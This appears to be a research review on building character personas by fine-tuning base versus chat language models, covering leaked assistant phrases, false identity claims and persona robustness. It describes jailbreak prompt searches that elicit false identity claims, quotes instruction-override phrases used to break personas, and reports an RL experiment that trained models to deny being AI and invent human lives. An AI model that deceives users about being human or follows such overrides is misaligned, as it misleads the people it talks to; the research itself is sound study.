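A base model is closer to neutral than a chat model in that no single speaker dominates its output, its replies vary more, and its messages are closer to what people write. But it still leans towards an assistant. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, even before any post-training, 68 to 77% of the base model's advice was comforting, depending on the judge, compared with 47 to 56% of the advice from people.

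The prompt may have contributed to this, because a question-and-answer format resembles a help page. The choice of model may have too, since the last part of Olmo 3's base training included instruction data. But neither would explain the helpful professionals in the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Few ships' cooks are among the people who write most of the web, and base models also inherit a bias towards those writers, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

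Chat and base models therefore both start out leaning towards characters other than Joost. In a chat model he has one strong competitor, the assistant, which training has to make less likely on every kind of question. A base model gives him many weaker competitors, including hobby bakers, food bloggers and help pages, some of which sound much like an assistant.

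## Where the stock phrases come from

A recent base model can also write as a chatbot instead of the persona, because a lot of chatbot text has appeared on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a persona-tuned model writes "as an AI language model", it may have learned the phrase from the post-training of the chat model it was built on, from persona data that another chat model wrote, or from chatbot text in its pretraining data. Starting from a base model rules out only the first of these sources.

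### The chat model's own training

Developers deliberately teach chat models to describe themselves, for example with the 240 fixed entries in OLMo 2's SFT data. Post-training probably also creates verbal habits that nobody planned. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that words such as "delve" and "surpass" appear far more often in scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5 than in preprint abstracts, news text or Wikipedia. No one outside OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT was trained on, so the comparison is indirect, but it makes pretraining an unlikely source of the habit. One hypothesis is that the people who supplied fine-tuning data spoke varieties of English in which "delve" is more common.

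Post-training also determines which name a chat model gives. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned from the output of OpenAI's GPT models. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to trick it into calling itself GPT, but it mostly named Microsoft as its developer, or Microsoft and OpenAI together. The researchers infer that Microsoft had carefully selected the training data about the model's identity.

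### Persona data from another chat model

A base model can pick up stock phrases from its fine-tuning data alone. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model tended to begin its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They blamed the data, so they filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues. They don't report how common the phrases were before or after filtering, and some chatbot text in Mistral's pretraining data could have contributed.

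Filtering can be crude. WizardLM, another early chat model, was trained on 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who wanted a version without the moralizing wrote a script that deleted every answer containing any string from a list. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), Willison found that 15,026 pairs had been removed, more than a fifth of the total. The banned strings included "I am an AI" and "I'm sorry,", but also "respectful" and "I'm an".

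Some deletions looked accidental to Willison. In one deleted pair, the instruction was to find the most frequent digit in a text, but the text was missing. The answer contained an apology "as an AI language model" and a request for the text. Requesting missing text is useful behavior for an assistant, though Joost should do it in his own words.

The same script would damage Joost's data. It would delete "I'm an old man and I've eaten worse", which is how he should talk, and keep "Great question! Here are three trusty ways to store bread", because nothing in it is on the list.

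The volunteer project described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) tried to keep such text out from the start. Its guidelines tell contributors not to copy and paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, without editing it. A developer who hires people to write Joost's lines would need the same rule and some way to check that they follow it.

### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Open pretraining datasets contain web pages from after ChatGPT's release. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large collection of pages crawled between 2013 and 2024. Its cleaning steps filter by web address, language, repetition and quality, then remove duplicates and personal information. None of the published steps is specifically for removing AI-written text.

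Academic writing shows how quickly chatbots' vocabulary has spread. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of open-access papers in the PMC database in 2022 and about 20% in 2024. In Dimensions, another database, "delve" rose from 0.46% to 4.3% of publications. These figures don't measure how much of the text chatbots wrote, since authors can also pick up a word by reading it. Either way, a base model trained on recent papers will learn some assistant vocabulary as part of ordinary human prose.

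Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing base and chat versions of the same models. They started with 50 prompts on subjects such as the model's developer and its team's location. An automated tool combined these with "jailbreak" text, which is designed to get around a model's training, and repeatedly revised the prompts that worked. A judge model counted how often the target falsely identified itself as another known system, such as Claude or GPT.

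| Model | Base: false identity claims | Chat: false identity claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

In all five pairs, the base version claimed a false identity more often than the chat version. With a chat template, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B could hold a normal conversation, and it called itself GPT in many of its answers. Lee and colleagues describe the base models as more "distilled", meaning more dependent on another model's output. But they also offer a simpler explanation, that pretraining data from the public internet contains other models' text. Post-training then teaches the chat version its own name, which mostly stops the false claims.

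The percentages overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the tool searched for prompts that would produce the behavior, and some of its templates involved role-play or strongly suggested an answer. When Lee and colleagues excluded prompts containing identity-related words, the rate for the chat model DeepSeek-V3 fell from 25% to 7%. They don't report this stricter count for the base and chat pairs, so the gap between them might also be smaller by that count.

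A base model can take on an assistant's identity without having read ChatGPT's output. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey published in March 2026, said that some models with only pre-2022 pretraining data claim to be Siri or Alexa after SFT on assistant data that gives no name. The commenter suggested that the model infers from the helpful replies that it must be an AI assistant, then takes the name of one it has read about. This is an anecdote, but it fits the persona selection model. If the commenter's explanation is right, a model trained on Joost's data might still describe itself as an assistant even if every stock phrase were deleted, because the remaining replies could still sound like an assistant's.

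### Models that give another model's name

Chat models also give other models' names, despite their identity training. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists early cases. Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin, and Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, sent a user who asked for technical details to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek attributed this to both companies having trained on a common dataset.

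The March 2026 survey tested 102 models without a system prompt, using questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third named another model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 39%. A later survey, *who do llms self identify as*, covered 190 models in eight languages and collected 320 short answers from each model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

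The later survey gave each model more chances to make a mistake, so the rise from a third to 60% doesn't mean the problem grew. A model that gives a wrong name 0.5% of the time has a 24% chance of doing so at least once in the earlier survey's 56 answers, and an 80% chance in 320 answers. In the later survey, the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, but the average was about 8%, so a minority of models accounted for most of the errors.

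Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* similarly found that models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Qwen2.5 models often gave a wrong name when asked in Korean, Russian or Spanish, but never in Chinese. Perhaps their identity training was mostly in Chinese and English, so they kept the names from pretraining in other languages. A developer who trains Joost only in English should therefore also ask him who he is in other languages.

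A wrong name can be a sign that a developer trained on another company's model, but it is often mistaken for proof. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of training on millions of exchanges with Claude. Text from the web is a likelier explanation when a model gives several names. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, called itself ChatGPT in answer to one question in Chinese and DeepSeek in answer to another.

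The name a model gives itself is also a poor guide to its style. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 study, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, which called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies to a set of test scenarios, while Kimi used them in 11%. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, called itself GLM by default. With a system prompt saying it was Claude, its use of these phrases rose from 12% to 42%. But it also said "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with 1% for Claude, so it seems to have learned a distorted version of Claude's style.

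Three days after the first test, Kimi no longer called itself Claude in any of 40 answers. According to the study, Moonshot probably made a fix on its servers. A developer can evidently suppress a wrong name quickly, so the absence of one is also weak evidence about a model's training.

### Why a leaked phrase doesn't prove a chat start

Suppose someone downloads a persona model of unknown origin, and it says "as an AI language model" at least once in 1,000 replies. As in the two-speaker calculation, this multiplies the odds that the persona was fine-tuned on a chat model rather than a base model. The multiplier is the probability of seeing the phrase if it was trained on a chat model, divided by the probability if it was trained on a base model.

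A stock phrase is informative about whether a persona was fine-tuned on a chat model only when the phrase is unlikely to have come from the persona data or the pretraining data. In an invented example, a chat model wrote the persona data and nobody cleaned it, so the phrase might appear in 90% of personas built on chat models and 60% of those built on base models. Seeing the phrase would then raise the chance that a persona was built on a chat model from 50% to only 60%. If people wrote all the persona data and pretraining ended before 2022, the figures might be 50% and 1%, and seeing the phrase would raise the chance from 50% to 98%.

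A name given with the stock phrase can help identify the starting model. A model that says Alibaba Cloud created it probably started as a Qwen chat model, since few other assistants would say this in persona data or on the web. "I'm ChatGPT" is much weaker evidence because the name is so common. It isn't even strong evidence against a Qwen chat start. Post-training reduced Qwen2.5's false identity claims almost to zero, but if persona training weakens the effect of that training, as the elasticity argument predicts, the GPT identity from pretraining could return. No one seems to have tested this on a persona.

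A developer with access to the persona data can find the source by experiment, first searching the data for the phrase. If it is there, the developer would delete the replies that contain it, retrain Joost from both a base model and a chat model of the same family, and compare the results.

| After deleting the phrase from the persona data | Likely source |
|---|---|
| It disappears from both models | Persona data |
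| It remains only in the chat start | The chat model's post-training |
| It remains in both models | Pretraining data, or assistant style left in the persona data |

The developer could separate the two possibilities in the last row by replacing the fine-tuning data with lines written by people. If the phrase still appears in the base start, it probably came from pretraining. Another check would be to start from a base model trained only on text from before November 2022, which could be built using a dataset with dated web pages, like FineWeb. None of the published comparisons of base and chat starts included these steps.

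### Training a chat model to deny being an AI

If the phrase does come from the chat model, a developer can try to train it out. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, describes an attempt to do this without specifying a new persona. The experimenter took the chat models Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained them with LoRA and reinforcement learning on about 200 questions about identity. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 on three criteria, which the experimenter combined into a reward:

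$$R = 0.60\,N + 0.20\,E + 0.20\,C$$

Here *N* is high when the answer doesn't refer to the speaker as an AI, *E* measures how engaging the answer is, and *C* measures whether the identity is coherent.

After training, both models denied being artificial and described invented human lives as their own. Mistral repeatedly described the same woman, usually called Maria, who was Catholic and either an immigrant to the United States or a child of immigrants. Llama's characters varied more, but most were working-class Americans with outdoor lives. When asked about an ordinary day, Llama consistently answered as a park ranger called Emily.

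The new identities depended on the wording of the question. When asked what it was if it wasn't human, Mistral said it was a house cat, and Llama named various wild animals. When asked what sort of artificial being it was if not an AI, Llama described itself as a cyborg and made up a story about its implants, while Mistral insisted it was Maria. Training had taught the models to avoid one answer, and they replaced it with whatever the question suggested.

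The retrained models' political answers changed too, though politics wasn't the subject of the training. The experimenter asked each model 35 questions on subjects such as immigration, guns and religion, plus 5 factual controls. GPT-5.4-mini rated each answer's politics from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive), and also rated its directness. The original chat models avoided taking a position, while the retrained ones answered directly in every category and gave more progressive answers on most subjects. One commenter suggested that both changes had the same cause, because a model that stops acting as a neutral assistant has to express some opinion.

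Another commenter objected that the judge had shaped the result. On this view, the personas show what GPT-5.4-mini finds engaging and coherent, rather than what the models would most naturally be if they weren't assistants. The training method, GRPO, gives this objection some force. For each question, it generates several answers and compares the reward of each one, *R*ᵢ, with the average for the group:

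$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and *s*ᴿ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely, and those with a negative *A*ᵢ become less likely.

Suppose a flat "No, I'm not" and a park ranger's life story both get 100 for *N*. If the denial gets 20 for engagement and 80 for coherence, its reward is 80, while a story that gets 90 for both has a reward of 96. Once every answer in the group avoids mentioning AI, *N* no longer distinguishes between them, and their rewards differ only because of the judge's ratings of engagement and coherence.

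The experimenter agreed that the engagement score was partly why the answers read like autobiographies. Without that score, the models had settled on flat denials and evasions. The commenter proposed giving a single point for any coherent answer that doesn't claim to be an AI, which would leave the judge less room to favor particular characters. The experimenter doubted this would work but hadn't tried it.

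The judge can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge and reward produced different characters in the two models. But Maria came from a single training run, which the experimenter sampled repeatedly. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs, so a second run might have produced a different character.

The experiment shows that a fairly small set of questions can remove a chat model's statements that it is an AI. It is much weaker evidence about style. The more direct political answers suggest that some of the assistant's caution disappeared too, though the engagement score may have rewarded directness. Nobody asked Maria to write code or correct a spreadsheet, tasks where the assistant's habits would be most likely to survive, and a commenter requested that test.

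### Training a chat model on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, removed assistant style from a chat model much more thoroughly. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, split them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to reproduce the passages from these descriptions, so every text the model learned to write was human prose.

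For comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate 50 authors, including the same 30. The prompt contained 20 sample passages and descriptions of the author's style and of what to write. Human writers from leading creative writing programs worked from the same instructions.

| Text | Flagged as AI by Pangram | Flagged as AI by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted chat models | 97% | 91% |
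| GPT-4o fine-tuned on one author | 3% | 0% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial AI-text detectors, and Pangram flagged none of the human writers' passages. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, so the 3% is one passage out of 30, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The prompted passages also came from three models and a larger set of authors. Neither the small sample nor this difference could explain a fall from 97% to 3%.

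Readers with creative writing training also noticed the difference when they compared an AI passage with a human one without knowing which was which. With prompting, the odds that they would choose the AI passage as closer to the author's style were 0.16 times the odds for the human one. After fine-tuning, they were 8.16 times as high. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same kind of comparison, reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases with prompting, but the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning.

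Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removed the assistant's habits rather than hiding them. Before fine-tuning, the number of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and the trained readers' preferences. Afterward it accounted for 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero. This drop is weaker evidence than the detector results, because the detector classified nearly all the fine-tuned passages as human-written, which left little variation for clichés to explain.

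The result contrasts with that of Naous and colleagues, whose user simulators, when fine-tuned from a chat model, still scored well below real users on a different detector after a million examples. GPT-4o is a much more capable model, and each copy had to learn only one person's prose. The training data per author was also large, at about 3 million tokens, judging by the median cost of $81 and the quoted price of $25 per million. That is roughly thirty times the likely size of Joost's dataset. But the fine-tuned models did no better for authors with more text, so even the smallest collections, at around a million tokens, may have been more than enough.

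Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models still identified as ChatGPT. Each model learned only to write passages on instruction, so it might not have used the author's voice in other tasks. To turn a model into Joost, the ship's cook, a developer would need to train it on conversations as well as prose. Otherwise, it could write excellent prose in the cook's voice but still introduce itself as an AI.

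One of the two experiments removed the assistant's identity but did not measure style in ordinary tasks. The other removed the assistant's style from one task but did not test identity. Both started only from chat models, so neither shows whether a base model would have needed less training or ended up with fewer traces of the assistant.

Adding a base model to the author experiment would be simple for any open model family, because SFT works from either checkpoint. Adding one to the reinforcement learning experiment would be harder, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, and a base model may not answer at all. Tunstall and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied DPO directly to the Mistral base model, which learned nothing useful from the preferences until they trained it with SFT first. The experimenter would need to train the base model briefly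 with SFT on human-written conversations, and train the chat model the same way to keep the comparison fair.

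## Does the persona hold when it is challenged?

A chat model trained to adopt a persona can answer every ordinary question in character and still drop the persona when a user tells it to stop pretending. Maiya and colleagues tried to train chat models to stay in character when challenged this way, and tested them in two ways.

### A constitution, a teacher and self-description

Their method begins with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements about the character. Joost's might include "I can't stand to see food thrown away" and "I use as few words as the job needs."

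The next stage is distillation from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. This teacher's system prompt contains the constitution and an instruction not to reveal its traits or add disclaimers. DPO then trains the smaller model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The training data leave out the system prompt, so the model learns to behave this way by default.

Maiya and colleagues added two terms to the DPO loss. One is an additional KL penalty, which should preserve more of the assistant if the anchoring argument is right. The other directly raises the probability of the teacher's answers, as SFT does, and should weaken the assistant.

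In the last stage, introspection, the distilled model wrote its own training data. It answered ten prompts 1,000 times each, producing diary entries about its beliefs, letters to an earlier version of itself and accounts of its backstory. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of these it could discuss anything, and in the other half the system prompt invited it to reflect on itself. The model was then trained on all this text with SFT.

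The two training stages used about 6 million and 8 million tokens per persona. Joost would be trained on only about 100,000, so he might be much less robust than these personas.

### Telling the model to drop the act

For the first test, Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts from a conversation dataset they hadn't used in training. To these they added, one at a time, eight instructions to stop role-playing, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They compared distillation alone and the full method with two ways of creating a persona without training. One put the constitution in the system prompt, and the other steered the model's activations towards the character.

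Their classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. They scored it with F1, which for one persona is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the sarcastic persona, *P* is the share of replies the classifier labeled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and *R* is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that the classifier labeled sarcastic. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing among 11 personas gives about 0.09.

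The prompted personas often fell back into the style of a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the models, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

The test's design makes it harder on prompted personas. One of the eight instructions is to ignore any previous instructions about style, which cancels the system prompt, and a fine-tuned persona has no such prompt. When the prompted model returns to the assistant, it may therefore just be following that instruction.

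The instructions also differ in what the user asks for. In some, the user asks the model to be itself, as in "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." A fully trained persona should stay in character when it reads this. In others, the user asks for a different manner, such as a neutral tone or the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". If Joost ignores that request, he stays in character but fails to do what the user asked. Both cases count as success in the average over all eight instructions, so the average mixes a strong identity with poor instruction following.

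Because the classifier has no "assistant" category, it has to assign a plain assistant reply to one of the 11 personas, probably a mild one such as the persona devoted to human flourishing. A model trained as that persona could revert completely to the assistant and still be classified as staying in character.

### Continuing from an assistant's reply

In the second test, the original chat model answered the user's first question. The user then wrote "Tell me more," and the persona-trained model wrote the next reply.

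| F1 score for the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After the full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The user doesn't challenge the persona here, but earlier replies in the assistant's voice pull the model back to that voice. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes a chat as a story in which the model writes the lines of a character called the Assistant. Characters rarely change their voice from one line to the next. If the previous reply was a numbered list of ways to store bread, the most natural reply to "Tell me more" is another item on the list. In the odds calculation for two speakers, the earlier reply is evidence that the assistant is speaking, and several hundred words of it may shift the odds more than a one-line order to stop acting.

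Fraile Navarro found a similar effect with Paul, the prompted persona whose description dropped out of the system prompt. None of 20 agents began to treat Paul as someone else when the user had just had a conversation with him that was rich in his character, but 8 of 10 did when the preceding exchange was a single automated status check. Putting the description back restored the persona in all 10 agents tested. A trained persona has no description to lose, but the text before its reply could still affect it in the same way.

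It isn't clear why introspection helped so much. Distillation used single questions and answers, so the model had no practice at continuing a conversation. It got this practice from the conversations with a copy of itself, but every earlier turn in them was in character, so the model still had no practice at taking over from an assistant. The diary entries and letters may have helped by stating directly who the speaker is. Or the improvement may have come just from training on 8 million more tokens.

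A control model trained on the same number of ordinary in-character replies would distinguish between these explanations. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data. *A list of research directions in character training*, a LessWrong post, also asks how much the reflections and the self-conversations each contribute.

Qwen had the lowest score at both stages. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the study, says in *Opening the black box of character training* that Qwen's built-in personality is harder to remove than Llama's or Gemma's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports the same difference for another trait. All four of its models could play a cautious character when prompted, but training instilled the character much more readily in the Gemma models than in the Qwen models. Neither study trained the base versions, so the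 resistance could come from Qwen's post-training or its pretraining.

Training reduces the differences between starting models. Maiya and colleagues had three chat models choose between pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. A base model and a chat model might converge in the same way, but they may have less in common to begin with than three chat models do.

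### When the persona is meant to be an AI

The sarcastic Llama model is still in role when it jokes that it has no surprised face because it is "just a language model", since its character is an AI assistant. The phrase may not be left over from the original chat model. Maiya and colleagues print the model's answers at three stages of training to a question about its favorite thing to discuss with humans. The original model wrote that it was a large language model without preferences or feelings, then listed eight subjects. After distillation, the model made a few sarcastic remarks about people, didn't mention being an AI, and even wrote that "we've developed technology to communicate with machines". After introspection, it called itself "just code running on servers somewhere".

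The AI identity therefore seemed to disappear and then return. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the final model had combined sarcasm with what it learned in its original alignment training. The introspection data probably contributed too, because the system prompt used to generate it calls the character "a new AI system" and the questions are about the character's training and its implications for future AI systems. These are single replies, so the pattern may not be typical, but they show that a statement such as "I'm an AI" can come from persona training itself.

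Using the same method would teach Joost that he is an AI, so the developer would have to describe him as a cook in the system prompt and ask how his views had changed over thirty years at sea instead of over his training.

Other answers contain less obvious traces of the original model. Asked to invite five historical figures to dinner, the original Llama model chose Leonardo da Vinci, Frida Kahlo, Albert Einstein, Virginia Woolf and Nelson Mandela. The fully trained remorseful persona apologized throughout its answer but still invited Leonardo, Kahlo and Einstein. A classifier that detects the apologetic style would count this answer as a success. The original model also tended to write haiku about winter and moonlight. In the example from the humorous persona, the haiku still mentioned snow after distillation, and only the full method replaced the snow with popcorn. These preferences might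 come from pretraining, in which case a persona fine-tuned on a base model would have them too.

### Replications and new settings

Maiya and colleagues released their trained models, and *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, tested ten of the personas in all three model families. On ordinary chat questions, the same classifiers scored 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The post compares these scores with the results of the "Tell me more" test, but its models answered a user's first question, with no earlier reply from the assistant. The scores therefore confirm that the personas are recognizable in chat, but they don't show whether the personas survive the challenge.

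The post also tested the models as agents. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then carried out a task in several steps and finished by sending an email. The classifier read only the text of the email.

| Model version | F1 on the emails |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | about 0.09, the level of chance |
| After distillation alone | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| After the full method | 0.29 to 0.55 |

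Much of the character had disappeared even though nobody had challenged it. But a commenter pointed out that the models might be suppressing the character only in emails, not in agent work generally. An email written on a user's behalf arguably should sound like the user. The classifiers were also trained on chat replies, so they may detect a persona less well in an email. Because they have no category for the assistant, a low score doesn't show that the assistant had returned.

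*Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, a replication on a personal blog, trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to be sycophantic. The smaller model's ranking of 144 traits after training had a correlation of 0.42 with its ranking before, while the larger model's had a correlation of 0.70. The larger model praised users who said the Earth was flat, but still told them it was round. These results suggest that a larger chat model keeps more of its original character, but they cover only one persona, and each ranking came from 2,000 comparisons rather than the 25,000 used in the original study.

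*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, another personal project, used five personas closer to Joost, all invented people, including an astrophysicist and a counselor. The experimenter changed the order of the stages to SFT on reflections, then SFT on dialogues, then DPO. When users tried to make Llama 3.1 8B break character, it did so 65% of the time before training and still did so 35% of the time afterward. This is weak evidence, because the write-up barely explains how breaks were scored and the experimenter completed only 47 of 440 planned runs.

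*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested the opposite conflict, in which a prompt supplies a harmful persona to a model trained to behave well. A prompt describing a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline model's average alignment score from 0.395 to 0.144. After training on beneficial traits, the score fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. The training made the model's character harder to override with a prompt. But developers already want these traits in an assistant, so the result doesn't show that a character unlike the assistant would be as stable.

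### Defending what the character believes

A persona can also keep its voice while giving up its opinions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained chat models as 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They used SFT on 300 questions and answers per persona and, separately, the method of Maiya and colleagues. The system prompt still described the persona during the tests.

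With plain SFT, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 98% of the time. The researchers then made it state a belief from the character's era that is now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. The user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Model | Defended the belief after plain SFT | Defended the belief after the full method |
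|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17% | 42% |

The models trained with SFT often retracted the claim while still speaking as the character. A test for stock phrases or the character's name would miss this kind of reversion. Joost might say, "Aye, you're right, throwing bread away is fine sometimes," and give up the opinion that defines him without mentioning AI.

On Llama, models trained with the full method defended only 13.5% of false claims that the character would also have rejected, so the method didn't just teach them to defend any claim. Some of the full method's advantage over SFT could come from the amount of training, because 300 examples per persona is far less data than the full method normally uses.

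Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Its scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. On Llama, SFT raised the score of the character's false beliefs by 0.05, and the full method raised it by 0.12. Even after the full method, the model's internal representation of the facts had changed much less than its answers.

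The modern facts come mostly from pretraining, so a Darwin trained from a base model would know them too. The readiness to back down may come from the assistant. When a statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the Llama personas defended it only 65% of the time after SFT, so they often backed down even when they were right. A persona trained from a base model might hold its ground better, but the experiment included only chat models.

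### Long conversations

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted personas fade over long dialogues. One explanation, reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. A persona stored in the weights should be less affected, but the few tests of fine-tuned personas over long dialogues give mixed results.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned three large models to play the participants in real court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, and then simulated whole meetings. They compared the first and last tenth of each meeting on how often one classifier accepted a line as plausible for its speaker, and how often another picked the right speaker from everyone present. The table gives the size of the change, regardless of direction, for the versions trained or prompted with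 labels for actions such as proposing a motion.

| Model | Change in plausible lines: prompted | Fine-tuned | Change in correctly attributed lines: prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning made the speakers more distinctive overall, with 20 to 33% of lines attributed to the right speaker, compared with 11 to 18% for prompting. It didn't clearly make them more stable. Many of the differences in the table are no larger than their reported uncertainties.

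The simulation wasn't a hard test of the persona in long conversations, because the models' input included only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting. By the end, that input no longer included the beginning, so a long history couldn't outweigh the persona. The system prompt also described the speaker throughout, and none of the other participants tried to get the speaker to act like an assistant.

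*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models make 102 daily trading decisions as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. Most of these personas came from prompts. When the researchers also applied SFT to Qwen3 8B, the training changed its behavior but didn't consistently make it more stable. With some personas, the model fell into a narrow habit, such as nearly always choosing the same action. Trading decisions reveal little about the assistant's voice, but these results show that fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee steady behavior over a long task.

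### The missing experiment

None of these challenge tests compares personas fine-tuned on a base model with personas fine-tuned on a chat model. They show that training can suppress the assistant, but not whether a base model would have had less of it to suppress. The closest evidence is a role-keeping test by Naous and colleagues, in which the two kinds of model stayed in role about equally well over a single reply.

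Some evidence suggests that the starting point would matter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gave 3-billion-parameter models the same first-person reflections on values, either throughout pretraining or only near its end. All the models then had identical SFT on 300,000 conversations. Those that had read the reflections from the start still followed the intended values better and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than those that had read them late. A base model and a chat model also differ in their earlier training, but in that experiment the early training and the SFT supported the same persona, whereas Joost would have to displace the assistant.

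A direct test could be to train Joost from both the base and final chat versions of Olmo 3 7B. Both models would first go through SFT on the same human-written dialogues, because DPO alone may teach a base model little. Both would then go through DPO on the same pairs of replies, each using a copy of itself saved after SFT as the reference model.

Each model normally writes its own reflections for the introspection stage, so here too the experimenter should give both models the same human-written set. A second version could let each model write its own, to show what happens when a developer uses the method as published.

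The two Joosts should be equally good at ordinary questions before anyone challenges them. Otherwise, a chat start that had simply learned the role faster would look more robust. The experimenter could save each model at several points and compare those with the same score for staying in character. Then, with no system prompt, each would face four kinds of challenge:

- A direct question about identity, such as "Are you an AI?"
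- The eight instructions to drop the act, with separate scores for those that ask the model to be itself and those that ask for another style.
- "Tell me more" after a reply written by an assistant that is unrelated to either model.
- A conversation of 100 rounds in which the model can read the whole history and the user occasionally asks for a checklist or a summary.

The third challenge needs a control, because a model might copy any voice that comes before its reply. The experimenter could replace the assistant's reply with one from a sports commentator and see whether Joost starts to sound like a commentator. If *a* is the rate at which he continues as the assistant and *c* the rate at which he continues as the commentator, the specific pull of the assistant is

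$$G = a - c$$

Suppose the chat start becomes the assistant 30% of the time and the commentator 10% of the time, and the base start's rates are 15% and 12%. *G* is then 20 points for the chat start and 3 for the base start, and the 17-point difference would be the part due to post-training. If *G* were the same for both, a chat start that slipped more often would just be more inclined to copy.

People who don't know which model wrote a reply should judge whether it sounds like Joost, an assistant or someone else. They should score the identity he claims separately from his style, and note whether he abandons an opinion when challenged. A classifier trained on their labels could then score the remaining replies.

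To detect a difference between reversion rates of 10% and 5% with an 80% chance of success, the usual formula for two proportions gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

conversations for each starting point. This assumes that the conversations are independent, but replies from one trained model share its quirks. The experimenter should therefore train perhaps five copies from each checkpoint and check that the difference appears across copies. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle at this size, since the experimenter behind *Teaching AI to Embody Characters* spent about $50 on 47 smaller training runs with an 8-billion-parameter model.

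## Why practitioners choose one starting point or the other

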